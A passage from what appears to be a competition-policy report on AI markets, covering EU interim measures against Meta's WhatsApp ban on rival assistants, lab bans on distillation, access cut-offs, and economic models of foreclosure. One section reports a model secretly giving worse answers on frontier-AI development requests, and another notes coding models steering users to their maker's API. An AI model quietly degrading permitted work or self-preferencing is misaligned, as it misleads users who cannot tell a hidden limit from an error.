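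### Acting before the investigation ends

The Commission can impose interim measures under a 2003 regulation if it finds a prima facie infringement and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. It has used this power only twice, first in 2019 against the chipmaker Broadcom.

The Commission argues that the case is urgent because the market for AI assistants could tip, meaning that one company gains so many users that others can no longer catch up. Abuse cases often take years, and a fine at the end wouldn't bring back a start-up that had closed in the meantime. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) stresses that smaller companies and newcomers can still challenge large ones. Meta had five working days to comply. If it doesn't, it risks fines of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover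 and daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest, which is a very long time in the market for AI assistants. It may preserve most of the competition that matters if the Commission is right. But if the Commission is wrong, Meta will have carried its rivals' messages for free during the years when people were choosing an assistant, with no obvious way to recover the fees.

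Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. Meta's most encouraging precedent is from 2001, when the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data. As Steptoe recounts, the court suspended the measures within months because the legal assessment was seriously open to doubt and the harm was not irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew them.

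Meta can fairly argue that the legal test is new and that the largest assistants have other ways to reach people. To show harm, the Commission will have to rely on the small assistants, because ChatGPT would have survived without WhatsApp. In mid-October 2026 Meta still listed access in the EEA as free.

### Open only where the law requires it

The Italian competition authority acted before the Commission. It began examining the WhatsApp ban in November 2025, warning of permanent damage to competition, and imposed interim measures in December, according to SCL's *European Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*. The Commission at first left Italy out of its case to avoid overlap. It has since absorbed the Italian investigation, according to European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta's antitrust breach* (2026).

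Zapia reported that Brazil also intervened. When the ban took full effect in January, Meta exempted users with Italian and Brazilian phone numbers. The outcomes in the two countries have since diverged, as Meta still charges assistants for messages to users in Brazil.

Meta allows general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it. By 15 October 2026 that meant 32 countries, namely Brazil, Türkiye and the 30 members of the EEA. Access in Türkiye became free that day. The ban still applies everywhere else, including the United States, Britain and India. Google said it would extend its British opt-out for publishers worldwide, but Meta has made no comparable concession. If technical load were Meta's main concern, its experience carrying assistants in 32 countries should help it plan for the rest.

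### A platform that never opened

The WhatsApp decision gives great weight to a platform's history and purpose, so it helps some excluded rivals much more than others. The table shows the test a dominant owner would probably face under the Commission's reasoning.

| What the owner did | Example | Probable test |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted rivals, then shut them out | WhatsApp | Indispensability not required |
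| Built an interface for outsiders but never admitted AI rivals | A new messaging service that bars assistants from the start | Arguable, with *Android Auto* favouring the rival |
| Kept the input entirely to itself | Google's search logs before the Digital Markets Act | *Bronner*, so the rival must prove indispensability |

The middle row shows that a company can't avoid liability simply by imposing the ban from the first day. The Enel X app had never been on Android Auto, and the Court looked at what Google had built the system for. A messaging service with an API for hotels and banks would have trouble arguing that it had built the API only for itself, though it could say that assistants are a different kind of user from the businesses it invited.

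A company that keeps its data wholly private is much safer from competition claims. A lab that wanted Meta's records of people's conversations with Meta AI would have to show that it couldn't develop a competitive assistant without them. It would almost certainly fail, because several companies have built excellent assistants with other data. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* notes that closed platforms don't make their users' interactions public, which strengthens companies that already operate at scale and can learn from their own data. It also considers a complaint of self-preferencing, but that would require WhatsApp to admit other assistants, so an owner that has never admitted a rival is hard to challenge on that ground too.

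Oddly, the law therefore treats a company that was open for three years more strictly than one that never shared anything. The main justification is reliance. Luzia and Zapia built products and attracted users on terms that Meta offered them, whereas nobody builds a business on data they have never seen. Reliance is a good reason to protect companies that already have access, but it does not help a newcomer facing a platform that has always been closed. To open such platforms, lawmakers have to impose a duty in advance, as the Digital Markets Act did for Google's search data. According to Steptoe, no duty in that Act fitted WhatsApp's treatment of assistants, which is why the Commission relied on Article 102.

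Interim measures would also be harder to justify for data than for access. If Meta wins its case, it can switch off the API for rival assistants the next day, but training on data handed over under a temporary order is much harder to reverse. A court would therefore have good reason to refuse such an order until the main case was over, by which time the data might matter much less.

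## AI labs: bans on training with model outputs

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell access to their models but forbid customers to use the outputs to build rival models. The labs routinely train on their own models' outputs, so the ban meets the definition of an asymmetric term. The labs have a better claim to this input than X has to its posts, because the outputs would not exist without the labs' spending. But the labs built the models from text that other people wrote, mostly without asking permission.

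### Why a model's answers are worth copying

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. To finish "The capital of Australia is", a good teacher might give Canberra 96 per cent, Sydney 3 per cent and everything else 1 per cent, while a weak student might give 60, 30 and 10. Developers usually measure the difference by adding up p × ln(p ÷ q) over the options, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, which here comes to about 0.36. Training pushes this sum towards zero, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher rates as more likely.

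A lab that distils its own model has all these probabilities. Customers usually see only the finished text, so outsiders use a cruder method. They send the teacher a large set of prompts, save the answers, and fine-tune the student to reproduce them. This works well because fine-tuning needs little data.

It is also very cheap. Suppose a developer wants 200,000 worked answers of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). At $25 per million tokens, the teacher model can generate them all for $5,000, while paying specialists $40 an answer would cost $8 million. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, which replaces more expensive human work.

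Distillation requires a student model that is already capable, so its developer still pays for pretraining, and the student learns only what the prompts cover. A lab that relies on distillation alone will tend to stay behind the model it copies, but it can stay close behind at a tiny fraction of the cost. The labs whose models are copied want to prevent that.

### What each lab forbids

OpenAI has banned training competing models on its outputs since at least 14 March 2023, when its terms said users may not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (OpenAI (2023)). OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of its contract for companies, made two exceptions. A customer could use outputs to build models that sort or classify data, as long as it kept those models in-house, and could use outputs to fine-tune models that OpenAI supplies. The fine-tuning exception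 allowed training on outputs when the improved model stayed on OpenAI's servers. A newer contract, in use by June 2025, keeps the ban "except for a Permitted Exception" (OpenAI).

Google began with a much broader rule. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), also dated 14 March 2023, barred users from developing "machine learning models or related technology" of any kind. By March 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which apply to developers who use Gemini, prohibited only models that compete with Google's developer services. Google has since added bans on extracting the model and, by April 2025, on replicating its underlying data (Google). ConductAtlas found that the ban on competing models was still in place in May 2026.

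Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves, and from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so (ConductAtlas). The clause was in the terms by April 2024 (Anthropic), and a later version added a ban on reselling the service.

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows using outputs to build tools for sentiment analysis, summarising, search and similar tasks, but prohibits using them to build general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended writing. The list of prohibited uses also includes "using Outputs as training targets for models". Read literally, that describes how most people would build the permitted tools, so a cautious customer would ask for written permission.

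The company behind Grok now has the strictest wording. Its customers used to contract with xAI and now contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, dated 27 October, forbid customers to train any AI system on the service's outputs unless their order form allows it, even if the system doesn't compete with Grok. A shop that trains a small spam filter on Grok's labels without that permission is in breach, though OpenAI's older terms and Anthropic's help page would both allow it.

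xAI's earlier rules were narrower about training but broader about products. Its previous business terms barred customers from using the service to help develop anything "similar to or competitive with" it (xAI). The general restrictions in the October contract no longer mention this, though they refer customers to a separate acceptable-use policy. For consumers, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective in April, banned building competing models or services and "distilling model data". The consumer terms of October also leave the list of prohibitions to that policy (SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026)).

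| | What a business customer may not do | Exceptions | In place by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develop competing models with outputs | Some, such as in-house classifiers under the older terms | March 2023 |
| Google | Develop models that compete with its Gemini developer services | None stated in the clause | March 2024, after a broader ban in March 2023 |
| Anthropic | Build a competing product or service, including a model | With Anthropic's approval | April 2024 |
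| SpaceXSI | Train any AI system on outputs | If the order form allows it | October 2026 in this form |

In return, paying business customers get limits on how the labs use their content. OpenAI promises not to develop its services with it, Anthropic may not train on it, and SpaceXSI makes a similar promise, subject to the customer's settings. This is a fairer bargain than X offers. Individuals and non-paying users get worse terms. Google may use what people submit to its unpaid Gemini services to improve its products and models, and anyone who uses Grok without logging in gives SpaceXSI full rights to train on the conversation, where the law permits.

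The bans are contract terms, so they bind only people who accept them. Chatbot answers are all over the public web, and a developer who collects them there has not accepted the terms. Even against a customer, a ban might be hard to enforce. In X's case against Bright Data, the judge would not let X control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. OpenAI and Anthropic both make the customer the owner of the output, so a court that followed the X ruling might ask why a customer can't train on its own property. The labs could answer that they are restricting the use of a service they own. Anthropic's clause fits that answer better than OpenAI's because it covers accessing the service to build a competitor, while OpenAI's restricts the output itself.

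### The charge of a double standard

The labs trained their models on books, articles, code and forum posts, usually without asking the authors. Anthropic lists publicly available information among the sources of personal data it trains on, and Google trains on YouTube videos whose creators can't refuse. Many writers and programmers resent that the same companies object when others train on their models' outputs.

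The labs argue that copyright law permits training on public text without a licence, and they forbid training on outputs through a contract that the customer has accepted. These positions are consistent because they rest on different areas of law. But this explains only why the labs are able to impose the ban, and does little to justify it to an author who had no contract in 2020 to restrict training on their work.

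The argument from investment is better. Anthropic says that customers who train competing models are "essentially using our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors". Customers pay for each answer, but labs set the price for people who want the answer, not a substitute for the model. If anyone could reproduce most of a model's ability for a few thousand dollars, the lab could not recover the cost of training it, and fewer labs would pay to train new models. Newspapers make nearly the same argument about AI summaries of their reporting, and a lab that relies on it should take theirs seriously.

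Anthropic also argues that copied models lose its safeguards and that it can't see how people use them. The first point is right, because a developer who collects a model's answers can discard the refusals, and the student model then learns the skills without the caution. But the ban doesn't match this danger very closely. It stops a careful competitor that would add good safeguards of its own, and it allows specialised tools with no safeguards. If safety were the main reason, Anthropic could offer permission to anyone who met a published safety standard. The ban is much better suited to protecting the business from direct competitors, which is a legitimate reason on its own.

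Security is the third reason, and it depends on who is copying.

### Allegations of copying on a large scale

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose cheap reasoning model had just startled the industry, had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In the same statement it called distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

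If the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $400,000 at $25 per million tokens. A price that low does little to prevent copying, so labs worry even about customers who pay in full, and a lab that wants to stop the copying has to detect it.

Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its claims about what the accounts did are credible, but outsiders can't check how it linked them to particular companies. The exchange counts also don't show how much of any rival model's ability came from Claude. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might have been useful for fine-tuning or grading, but they couldn't account for all of a frontier model's ability.

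Contract terms do little against a company in another country that opens accounts under false names. The labs have turned to technical measures, such as showing users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, include one against distillation.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI lose access to Claude

Anthropic has gone further than enforcing its terms against anonymous accounts. It has cut off named companies.

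Windsurf sold a coding tool that ran largely on other companies' models, including Claude. In spring 2025, reports spread that OpenAI was about to buy it. In June, according to Windsurf, Anthropic "cut off nearly all of our first-party capacity" for its Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. *Anthropic ToS changes 2025*, an unsigned web page, reproduces Windsurf's statement. Windsurf told customers who wanted Claude to bring their own key, which meant connecting their own Anthropic account to Windsurf and paying Anthropic directly.

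Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". His reaction is understandable, since Anthropic had limited computing power and a rival was expected to buy Windsurf. But OpenAI did not own Windsurf when Anthropic acted, and the purchase collapsed in July. The customers who lost their usual service were mostly programmers with no connection to OpenAI. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, adds that Anthropic was then building up Claude Code, its own coding tool, for the same customers.

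Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. According to Brookings, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude's coding, writing and safety with those of its own models, and Anthropic said OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's engineers had also been using its coding tools, in breach of its terms, and that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception is important for outside safety research, but evaluation is hard to separate from competitive use, because a lab that measures a rival's model learns where its own is weak.

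In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Brookings reports that xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its own model. This was probably the clearest breach of the three, though xAI presumably wanted help writing code, like other Claude users.

None of these companies was ruined. Windsurf found other models, and OpenAI and xAI make their own. Brookings thinks a cut-off works only against a company with no alternative, and in March 2026 several labs had coding models of similar quality. It also cites a venture capitalist's guess that start-ups seeking money from his firm had an 80 per cent chance of using a Chinese open model, whose trained weights anyone can download. These alternatives constrain the American labs, but the American market is concentrated. By an estimate Brookings cites, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held 40, 27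 and 21 per cent of the $37 billion that companies spent at the end of 2025, and all three want to sell coding tools.

### Selling to companies you compete with

A lab that sold only models would want every app maker as a customer, but one that also sells apps competes with some of its best customers. Cursor was one of Anthropic's largest customers when Anthropic released its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for coding tools and together held more than 70 per cent of it. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and the share prices of RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell software and information to lawyers, fell.

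Brookings says that every major lab has a policy allowing it to cut off competing app makers. This is true of Anthropic but too broad for the others, at least based on the clauses Brookings quotes. A company that builds a coding app on Claude is offering "a competing product or service", so Anthropic could call it a breach. Google and OpenAI forbid competing models, so a company that builds the same app on Gemini or GPT without training a model has not broken those clauses, although either lab may have other grounds for ending the contract.

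Anthropic has sold Claude to Cursor for years without invoking the clause. Enforcing it would have lost Anthropic a great deal of revenue and sent Cursor's developers to OpenAI. A customer's protection therefore depends on the revenue it brings in, and weakens as the lab's own app grows. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator has proposed a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, which would protect them more firmly.

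#### Cursor under SpaceX

Anthropic had blocked xAI from accessing Claude through Cursor. In 2026 SpaceX, which already owned xAI, bought Cursor, and by early December it had renamed the tool Grok Build.

Before the purchase, Cursor did best by offering whichever model its users liked, because it had no frontier model of its own to promote. Its new owner earns more when a developer chooses Grok, and can make Grok the default or price it lower without removing rival models. That would be self-preferencing in the ordinary sense, and much harder to object to than a ban.

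Rival labs have their own reason to withdraw their models from the tool. Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's supply of Claude over a purchase that never took place, and a completed purchase gives it a stronger reason to do so. When a developer uses Claude inside the tool, the tool's owner can see the request, the answer, and whether the developer kept the code. Anthropic's terms clearly forbid training Grok on Claude's answers, but they are less clear about records of which suggestions developers accepted, which are a kind of feedback a rival can't buy. However, leaving would cost Anthropic sales and give Grok the developers who stayed with the tool.

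#### Models that recommend their maker

A lab can also favour its own products through the code its model writes. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, has studied coding models that favour their maker's API. Programmers who ask an assistant to add a chatbot to a website often don't say whose model to use, so the assistant chooses. If it chooses its maker's model, the lab gains a customer that never compared suppliers, and the choice tends to stay because people rarely revisit working code.

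This preference need not be deliberate. A model may handle its maker's API best simply because its training data included more of its maker's documentation. The effect on rivals is the same either way, but a lab that had trained the preference in could be told to remove it, whereas an accidental one calls for testing that few customers will do themselves.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

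In June 2026 Anthropic, which already restricted what customers could do with Claude's answers, began restricting the answers themselves. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page document on the model's safety, *System Card* (2026). In a passage quoted in full in Ready's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Anthropic announced measures that would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as those about pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

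Fable 5 openly routed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. Here, the same model would keep answering, but its answers would be worse and the user would not be told. Anthropic said it could do this by altering the prompt before it reached the model, adding a steering vector (a fixed adjustment to the model's internal signals that pushes its behaviour in one direction), or fine-tuning a small set of extra parameters.

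Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. The figure is reassuring for ordinary programmers but is a poor measure of the harm to those affected, because the restriction was aimed at the few companies that train large models.

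Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism from people who seldom agree. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

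Howard proposed the reverse, that the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier work while everyone else may. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stand still. It probably wouldn't for long, because rivals with models nearly as good would use the best one to catch up, and one of them would then pass it. But the criticism still holds. If the danger is that strong models speed up AI development, Anthropic's own use of Fable 5 contributes to it at least as much as a customer's.

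Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app and trains a ranking model for it, raised the practical objection about trust. He pointed out that a bad answer could now come from a model error, an impossible problem, or a hidden restriction. A customer who is refused knows to go elsewhere, but one who doesn't know the answers are worse keeps paying and making mistakes. For this reason, economists who model degraded access treat it as a serious alternative to outright refusal.

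Anthropic backed down within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said, and apologised. It began visibly sending flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and gave developers who used the API a reason for each refusal. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard, rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible one has to be robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The reasoning is sound as engineering, and Anthropic warned that more legitimate work might now trigger the limits by mistake.

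The restriction itself stayed in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported two reasons for it. The first was the ban on building competing systems, which Anthropic called standard in the industry. The second was national security, since Anthropic did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips and erode the American lead. National security is a strong reason to refuse to optimise an adversary's chip, but a weaker one for sorting requests by subject, because an American university building a training pipeline asks much the same questions as a Chinese lab. Checking who the customer is would serve the security aim better, though with some loss of privacy and convenience, and competition would then be the only reason for any remaining limits.

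Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that explanation. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is usually sympathetic to safety concerns, thought Anthropic was entitled to stop others from using Fable to develop frontier models, even if its motive was partly commercial. He thought the real mistake was the secrecy. His view of what a company may do with its own product is hard to fault while customers can buy a comparable model elsewhere. It is harder to defend if one lab's model gets so far ahead that researchers need it to do competitive work.

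## What the exempting firm gains

A firm loses revenue when it refuses a paying customer. Anthropic gave up sales when it cut off Windsurf, and X earns nothing from a lab that its training ban keeps away. An owner that writes such a rule presumably expects to gain more than it gives up, though an influential group of scholars argued that it almost never can.

### The single monopoly profit

Robert Bork and others of the Chicago School, who wanted courts to interfere less in business, argued that a monopolist can earn only a "single monopoly profit". It can collect all of that profit by charging for its input, they reasoned, so it has no reason to shut rivals out.

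Suppose a platform is the only source of some data that every AI assistant needs. Customers will pay $20 a month for an assistant, which costs $12 a month to provide, not counting the data. If many equally good companies compete to sell assistants, the platform can charge them $8 per customer for the data, and they just cover their costs. If it bans them and sells its own assistant for $20, it spends the $12 itself and keeps the same $8. If one rival could provide the assistant for $10, the platform could charge that rival almost $10 for the data, so a ban would reduce its profit.

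Salop, in *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement*, replies that the argument is valid only under three extreme conditions:

1. The owner is an unregulated monopolist, and no newcomer can realistically enter its market.
2. Buyers need a fixed amount of the input for each unit they sell, so they can't use less of it when the price rises.
3. The market for the finished product is perfectly competitive.

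The AI market fails the third condition most clearly. Only a few labs sell frontier models, and each subscriber brings in more than it costs to serve, so a lab gains by taking subscribers from a rival. The second condition fails for training text, because a lab can use fewer of X's posts and more of something else if the posts are expensive. X therefore can't collect the full value of its posts through their price.

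Chicago scholars accepted an exception to the first condition. If the law caps the price of the input, the owner can't collect its profit there and may try to collect it from the finished product instead. Google is now in that position in Europe, where it must share search data for little more than cost. If the platform in the example above could charge only $1 for data worth $8, each customer it won from a rival would be worth $7 more than the licence fee it lost.

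Bork also thought that exclusion mostly rearranges who trades with whom. If one shoe manufacturer buys a chain of shops and stops supplying other shops, rival manufacturers lose the chain as a customer but can supply those shops instead. Salop answers that this holds in markets with many small suppliers. If there are only three large suppliers selling different products, losing one leaves the remaining shops with fewer options, and the other two can raise their prices. Similarly, if X and YouTube both keep their material from outside labs, the data owners who still sell face less competition and could raise their prices.

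### Raising rivals' costs

In a survey of vertical integration theories, Riordan (2005) attributes the single monopoly profit argument to the Chicago School and the main reply to later economists. They argue that an input's owner can gain without driving anyone out of business, because it only has to make its rivals' products more expensive or worse.

Suppose two companies each sell an assistant for $20 a month, and one of them owns a platform. The owner denies its rival the platform's data, and substitutes cost the rival an extra $3 a month per subscriber. The rival raises its price to $22. The owner can now charge $21, attract some of the rival's customers and earn an extra dollar a month from each existing subscriber. If it has 5 million subscribers, that dollar adds up to $60 million a year, not counting revenue from customers who switch.

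In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) turned this idea into two questions for courts: does the conduct unavoidably and significantly raise competitors' costs, and if so, do the higher costs let the excluding firm raise its own price above the competitive level? The second question separates harm to competition from harm to a competitor. Krattenmaker and Salop expected few complaints to meet both conditions.

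X's training ban would probably fail the first question, since a lab can replace old posts with other public writing at modest cost. Meta's fee for WhatsApp assistants would easily pass it for small companies that had designed their assistants for messaging apps, because few could have afforded the fee. The second question is harder in Meta's case. Meta AI is free, so any harm would have to be a worse assistant or more advertising, and dissatisfied users can open ChatGPT instead.

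### When blocking a rival pays

Competition authorities use three quantities to estimate whether a company would profit from cutting off a rival. The European Commission (2026) included them in its draft merger guidelines in April. The departure rate is the share of the rival's customers who leave because of the restriction. The diversion ratio is the share of those departing customers who switch to the company's product, and the margin is the company's profit on each customer who switches.

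Take a platform that could license its data to a rival AI company for $60 million a year. The rival has 10 million subscribers. If the platform blocks it, 40 per cent of the people who leave the rival will join the platform's own assistant, and each will bring a margin of $200 a year. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is a standard one:

gain from blocking = subscribers × departure rate × diversion ratio × margin − lost licence fee

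| Rival's subscribers who leave | Who join the platform's product | Margin they bring | Result after losing the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (200,000) | 80,000 | $16 million | $44 million loss |
| 7.5% (750,000) | 300,000 | $60 million | Break-even |
| 10% (1 million) | 400,000 | $80 million | $20 million gain |

Only the departure rate differs between rows, and it depends mainly on how hard the data is to replace. If the rival can find something nearly as good, its subscribers notice little and stay, and the platform has given up $60 million for little in return. If the data has no good substitute, the rival's product gets noticeably worse and the ban is profitable. The same owner can therefore have a strong motive to restrict live retrieval of its data and hardly any to restrict training on it.

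The lost licence fee matters as much as the departure rate. Before Meta banned AI companies' assistants from WhatsApp, it charged nothing for their replies, so it gave up almost nothing with the ban and would have gained by winning even a few of their users. Cursor, by contrast, was one of Anthropic's largest customers, so refusing to sell it Claude would be profitable only if a large proportion of Cursor's users switched to Claude Code.

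An owner can gain more from a restriction by choosing whom to block. The European Commission notes that the incentive is especially strong when a company can target its closest competitors and keep selling to everyone else. X's contracts leave it free to do this.

#### Charging more instead

Even in the last row of the table, the platform would often do better to charge the rival for the data than to block it. Suppose the rival also earns $200 a year from each subscriber. Losing a million of them would cost it $200 million a year, so it should be willing to pay nearly that much for the data. The platform gains $80 million by blocking, so any fee between $80 million and $200 million is better for both companies than a ban.

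A platform can still charge more for its data if it owns an AI product. Suppose a deal is worth $200 million and the two sides split the benefit evenly. A platform with no AI product gets nothing if the talks fail, so the fee is $100 million. A platform with its own assistant gets $80 million from the rival's departing subscribers if the talks fail, so the fee is that $80 million plus half of the remaining $120 million, or $140 million. The rival keeps the data but pays $40 million more, only because the seller is also a competitor.

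Owners may nevertheless prefer a ban. A licence lasts for a fixed term, but a model keeps what it learned, so the fee would have to cover years of stronger competition that neither side can forecast. The European Commission accepts that a company may lose money on a restriction at first to deprive its rivals of scale, discourage them from investing, or secure customers for later. It thinks this motive is strongest where data and users reinforce each other.

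The first row of the table shows how long such an owner would have to wait to come out ahead. Suppose the rival loses another 200,000 subscribers every year because of the ban, and 80,000 of them join the platform's assistant each time and stay. The platform would gain $16 million in the first year, $32 million in the second and so on, but lose $60 million a year in fees, so it would be ahead overall only in the seventh year. Few companies could plan that far ahead in AI, so a long-term motive is much more convincing when the rival is already close to losing the scale it needs.

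### Worse access at the same price

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that keeps selling to its rivals but gives them worse service. The company sells API access to its AI model and also sells its own app built on that model. Several identical rivals build competing apps on the same API. Each app's quality depends partly on its developer's own work and partly on the service it gets from the model, such as speed, reliability, length limits and features. Users choose among the apps by quality and price, with some variation in taste.

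The owner decides how good a service each app gets. It gives its own app better service than its rivals' when

α × m × S × (1 − S + r) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the owner gains when users move to its app, where α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the model, m is the owner's profit margin on its app, S is that app's share of users, and r is each rival's share. The right side is the API income the owner loses when worse service drives rivals away, where p is the API price, ρ is the chance that a rival builds on the API, and η measures how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, q.

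The gap in service therefore widens when apps depend more heavily on the model and when the owner earns more from its own app. It narrows when rivals can leave easily. It also narrows when the API price is high, because the owner then loses more revenue if a rival leaves. Rivals with worse service also put less effort into their own apps, since each improvement attracts fewer users, so users are harmed by both the worse service and the reduced effort.

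The same reasoning should apply to data. The search data Google supplied under its first European licence arrived months late and lacked nearly all the rare queries, and Google had no competing income from the scheme to protect. Slack's search API is also weaker for customers who haven't bought Slack's own AI search.

Besanson then adds a second period, with a strategy called "open early, closed late". The owner first treats everyone equally so that developers build on its service. Once they would have to pay to move elsewhere, it degrades their access until they are almost ready to leave. If a developer could earn $10 million with another supplier but would spend $3 million on switching, the owner can reduce the developer's profit to $7 million before it leaves. Developers who expect this may never build on the service, which hurts both sides. The strategy fits the timing of Slack's and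 Meta's changes quite well, although timing alone doesn't show that either company planned them.

#### What the model can't settle

The directions of the effects in Besanson's model are more useful than its numbers. Besanson applies the model to four companies, calls the results illustrative, and ranks Google and OpenAI as having the strongest incentive to discriminate. The implied quality gap for Google is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the published inputs (α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4, 20 rivals and a cost parameter of 1), the published formula gives a gap below about 0.084 whatever Google's share of users. Besanson also scores each company on how many products it owns and how hard it is to leave. Neither score appears in the formula, so the ranking rests on judgement, though it may still be right.

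The model also assumes a single supplier, whereas a developer in 2026 can choose among several strong models. Besanson acknowledges that software for routing requests between suppliers makes switching easier and so weakens the motive to discriminate. Besanson finds that Anthropic has almost no reason to discriminate in favour of its consumer chatbot, because about 80 per cent of its revenue came from businesses and the API. The concern is greater in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools built on Claude, though Besanson found no public evidence of preferential treatment as of April 2026.

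Detecting such treatment would be difficult. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7, developers complained that its predecessor had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a shortage of capacity or a change in workload could look the same from outside, and proposes sending identical requests through a company's own app and its API for several months. This test would need care, because a company's own app usually gives the model extra instructions and tools.

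### Gains that don't depend on hurting rivals

A company that owns both an input and the product made with it may also run the two more efficiently. Its lab doesn't have to negotiate a licence or pay a supplier's profit margin on top of its own. This is the best economic argument for letting platforms use their own data on easier terms than they give others.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) studies that gain. In the paper's model, a developer charges a separate company each time that company's app uses the developer's AI model. The app company adapts the model to its customers, and what it learns makes further work on the same model cheaper. In the second period a rival developer offers another model, and the app company can switch, but its experience doesn't transfer. The paper calls this learning a "data flywheel", but only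 the app company's know-how accumulates. The developer's AI model doesn't improve, so the paper can't show what exclusive training data is worth.

Merging the developer and the app company removes the fee between them, which encourages more work on the app, but it also ties the app to the developer's model. The merger raises joint profit, user benefits and total welfare when the learning effect is strong, and can lower all three when it is weak.

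The parameters Xu and colleagues use for their charts show how large the second effect can be. With no learning, the merged company's app has a quality of about 6.3 in both periods. Separate companies start at 3.1, because the fee discourages investment, but reach 14.1 in the second period by switching to the rival model, which is cheaper to adapt. With these parameters, users are better off with the merger only if the first period's experience more than halves the cost of adapting the model.

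SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is close to this situation, except that Cursor had already learned to work with several companies' models. Xu and colleagues also consider a merged firm that may use a rival's model for some of its work, and find that this access improves on a complete tie whenever the firm uses it. By that reasoning, Grok Build's users would gain more from the purchase if Claude remained available and the tool used Claude for the tasks Claude did better.

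Salop warns against assuming that such a saving reaches customers. When a platform's own product takes a customer from a rival that pays for the input, the platform loses the rival's payment, so being exempt from the fee gives it less reason to cut its price than one might expect. The companies could also have avoided the double margin without merging, for example by agreeing on a fixed annual fee instead of a per-use charge.

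### Whether exclusive data gives a lasting lead

An owner that profits from a ban this year may lose its advantage next year if rivals find other data. The case for a lasting lead is strongest for search logs and other usage records, where the leader benefits from a feedback loop. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, by Abbott and Marar, quotes a passage from the US complaint against Google in which the company's former chief executive said "Scale is the key" when naming its biggest strength in search.

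Video is another good candidate. A lab building a video generator can't easily assemble a collection like YouTube's from other sites or commission one. Television archives are an alternative, but they are smaller and contain little of the ordinary footage people film themselves.

Abbott and Marar nevertheless think that regulators have exaggerated the problem. They treat data as a cost like any other, which developers can meet by raising money to buy, license or collect what they need. They also argue that having suitable data matters more than having a lot of it. A face-recognition system for a large American city, for example, would work better if trained on 100,000 varied faces than on a million of the same sex or race.

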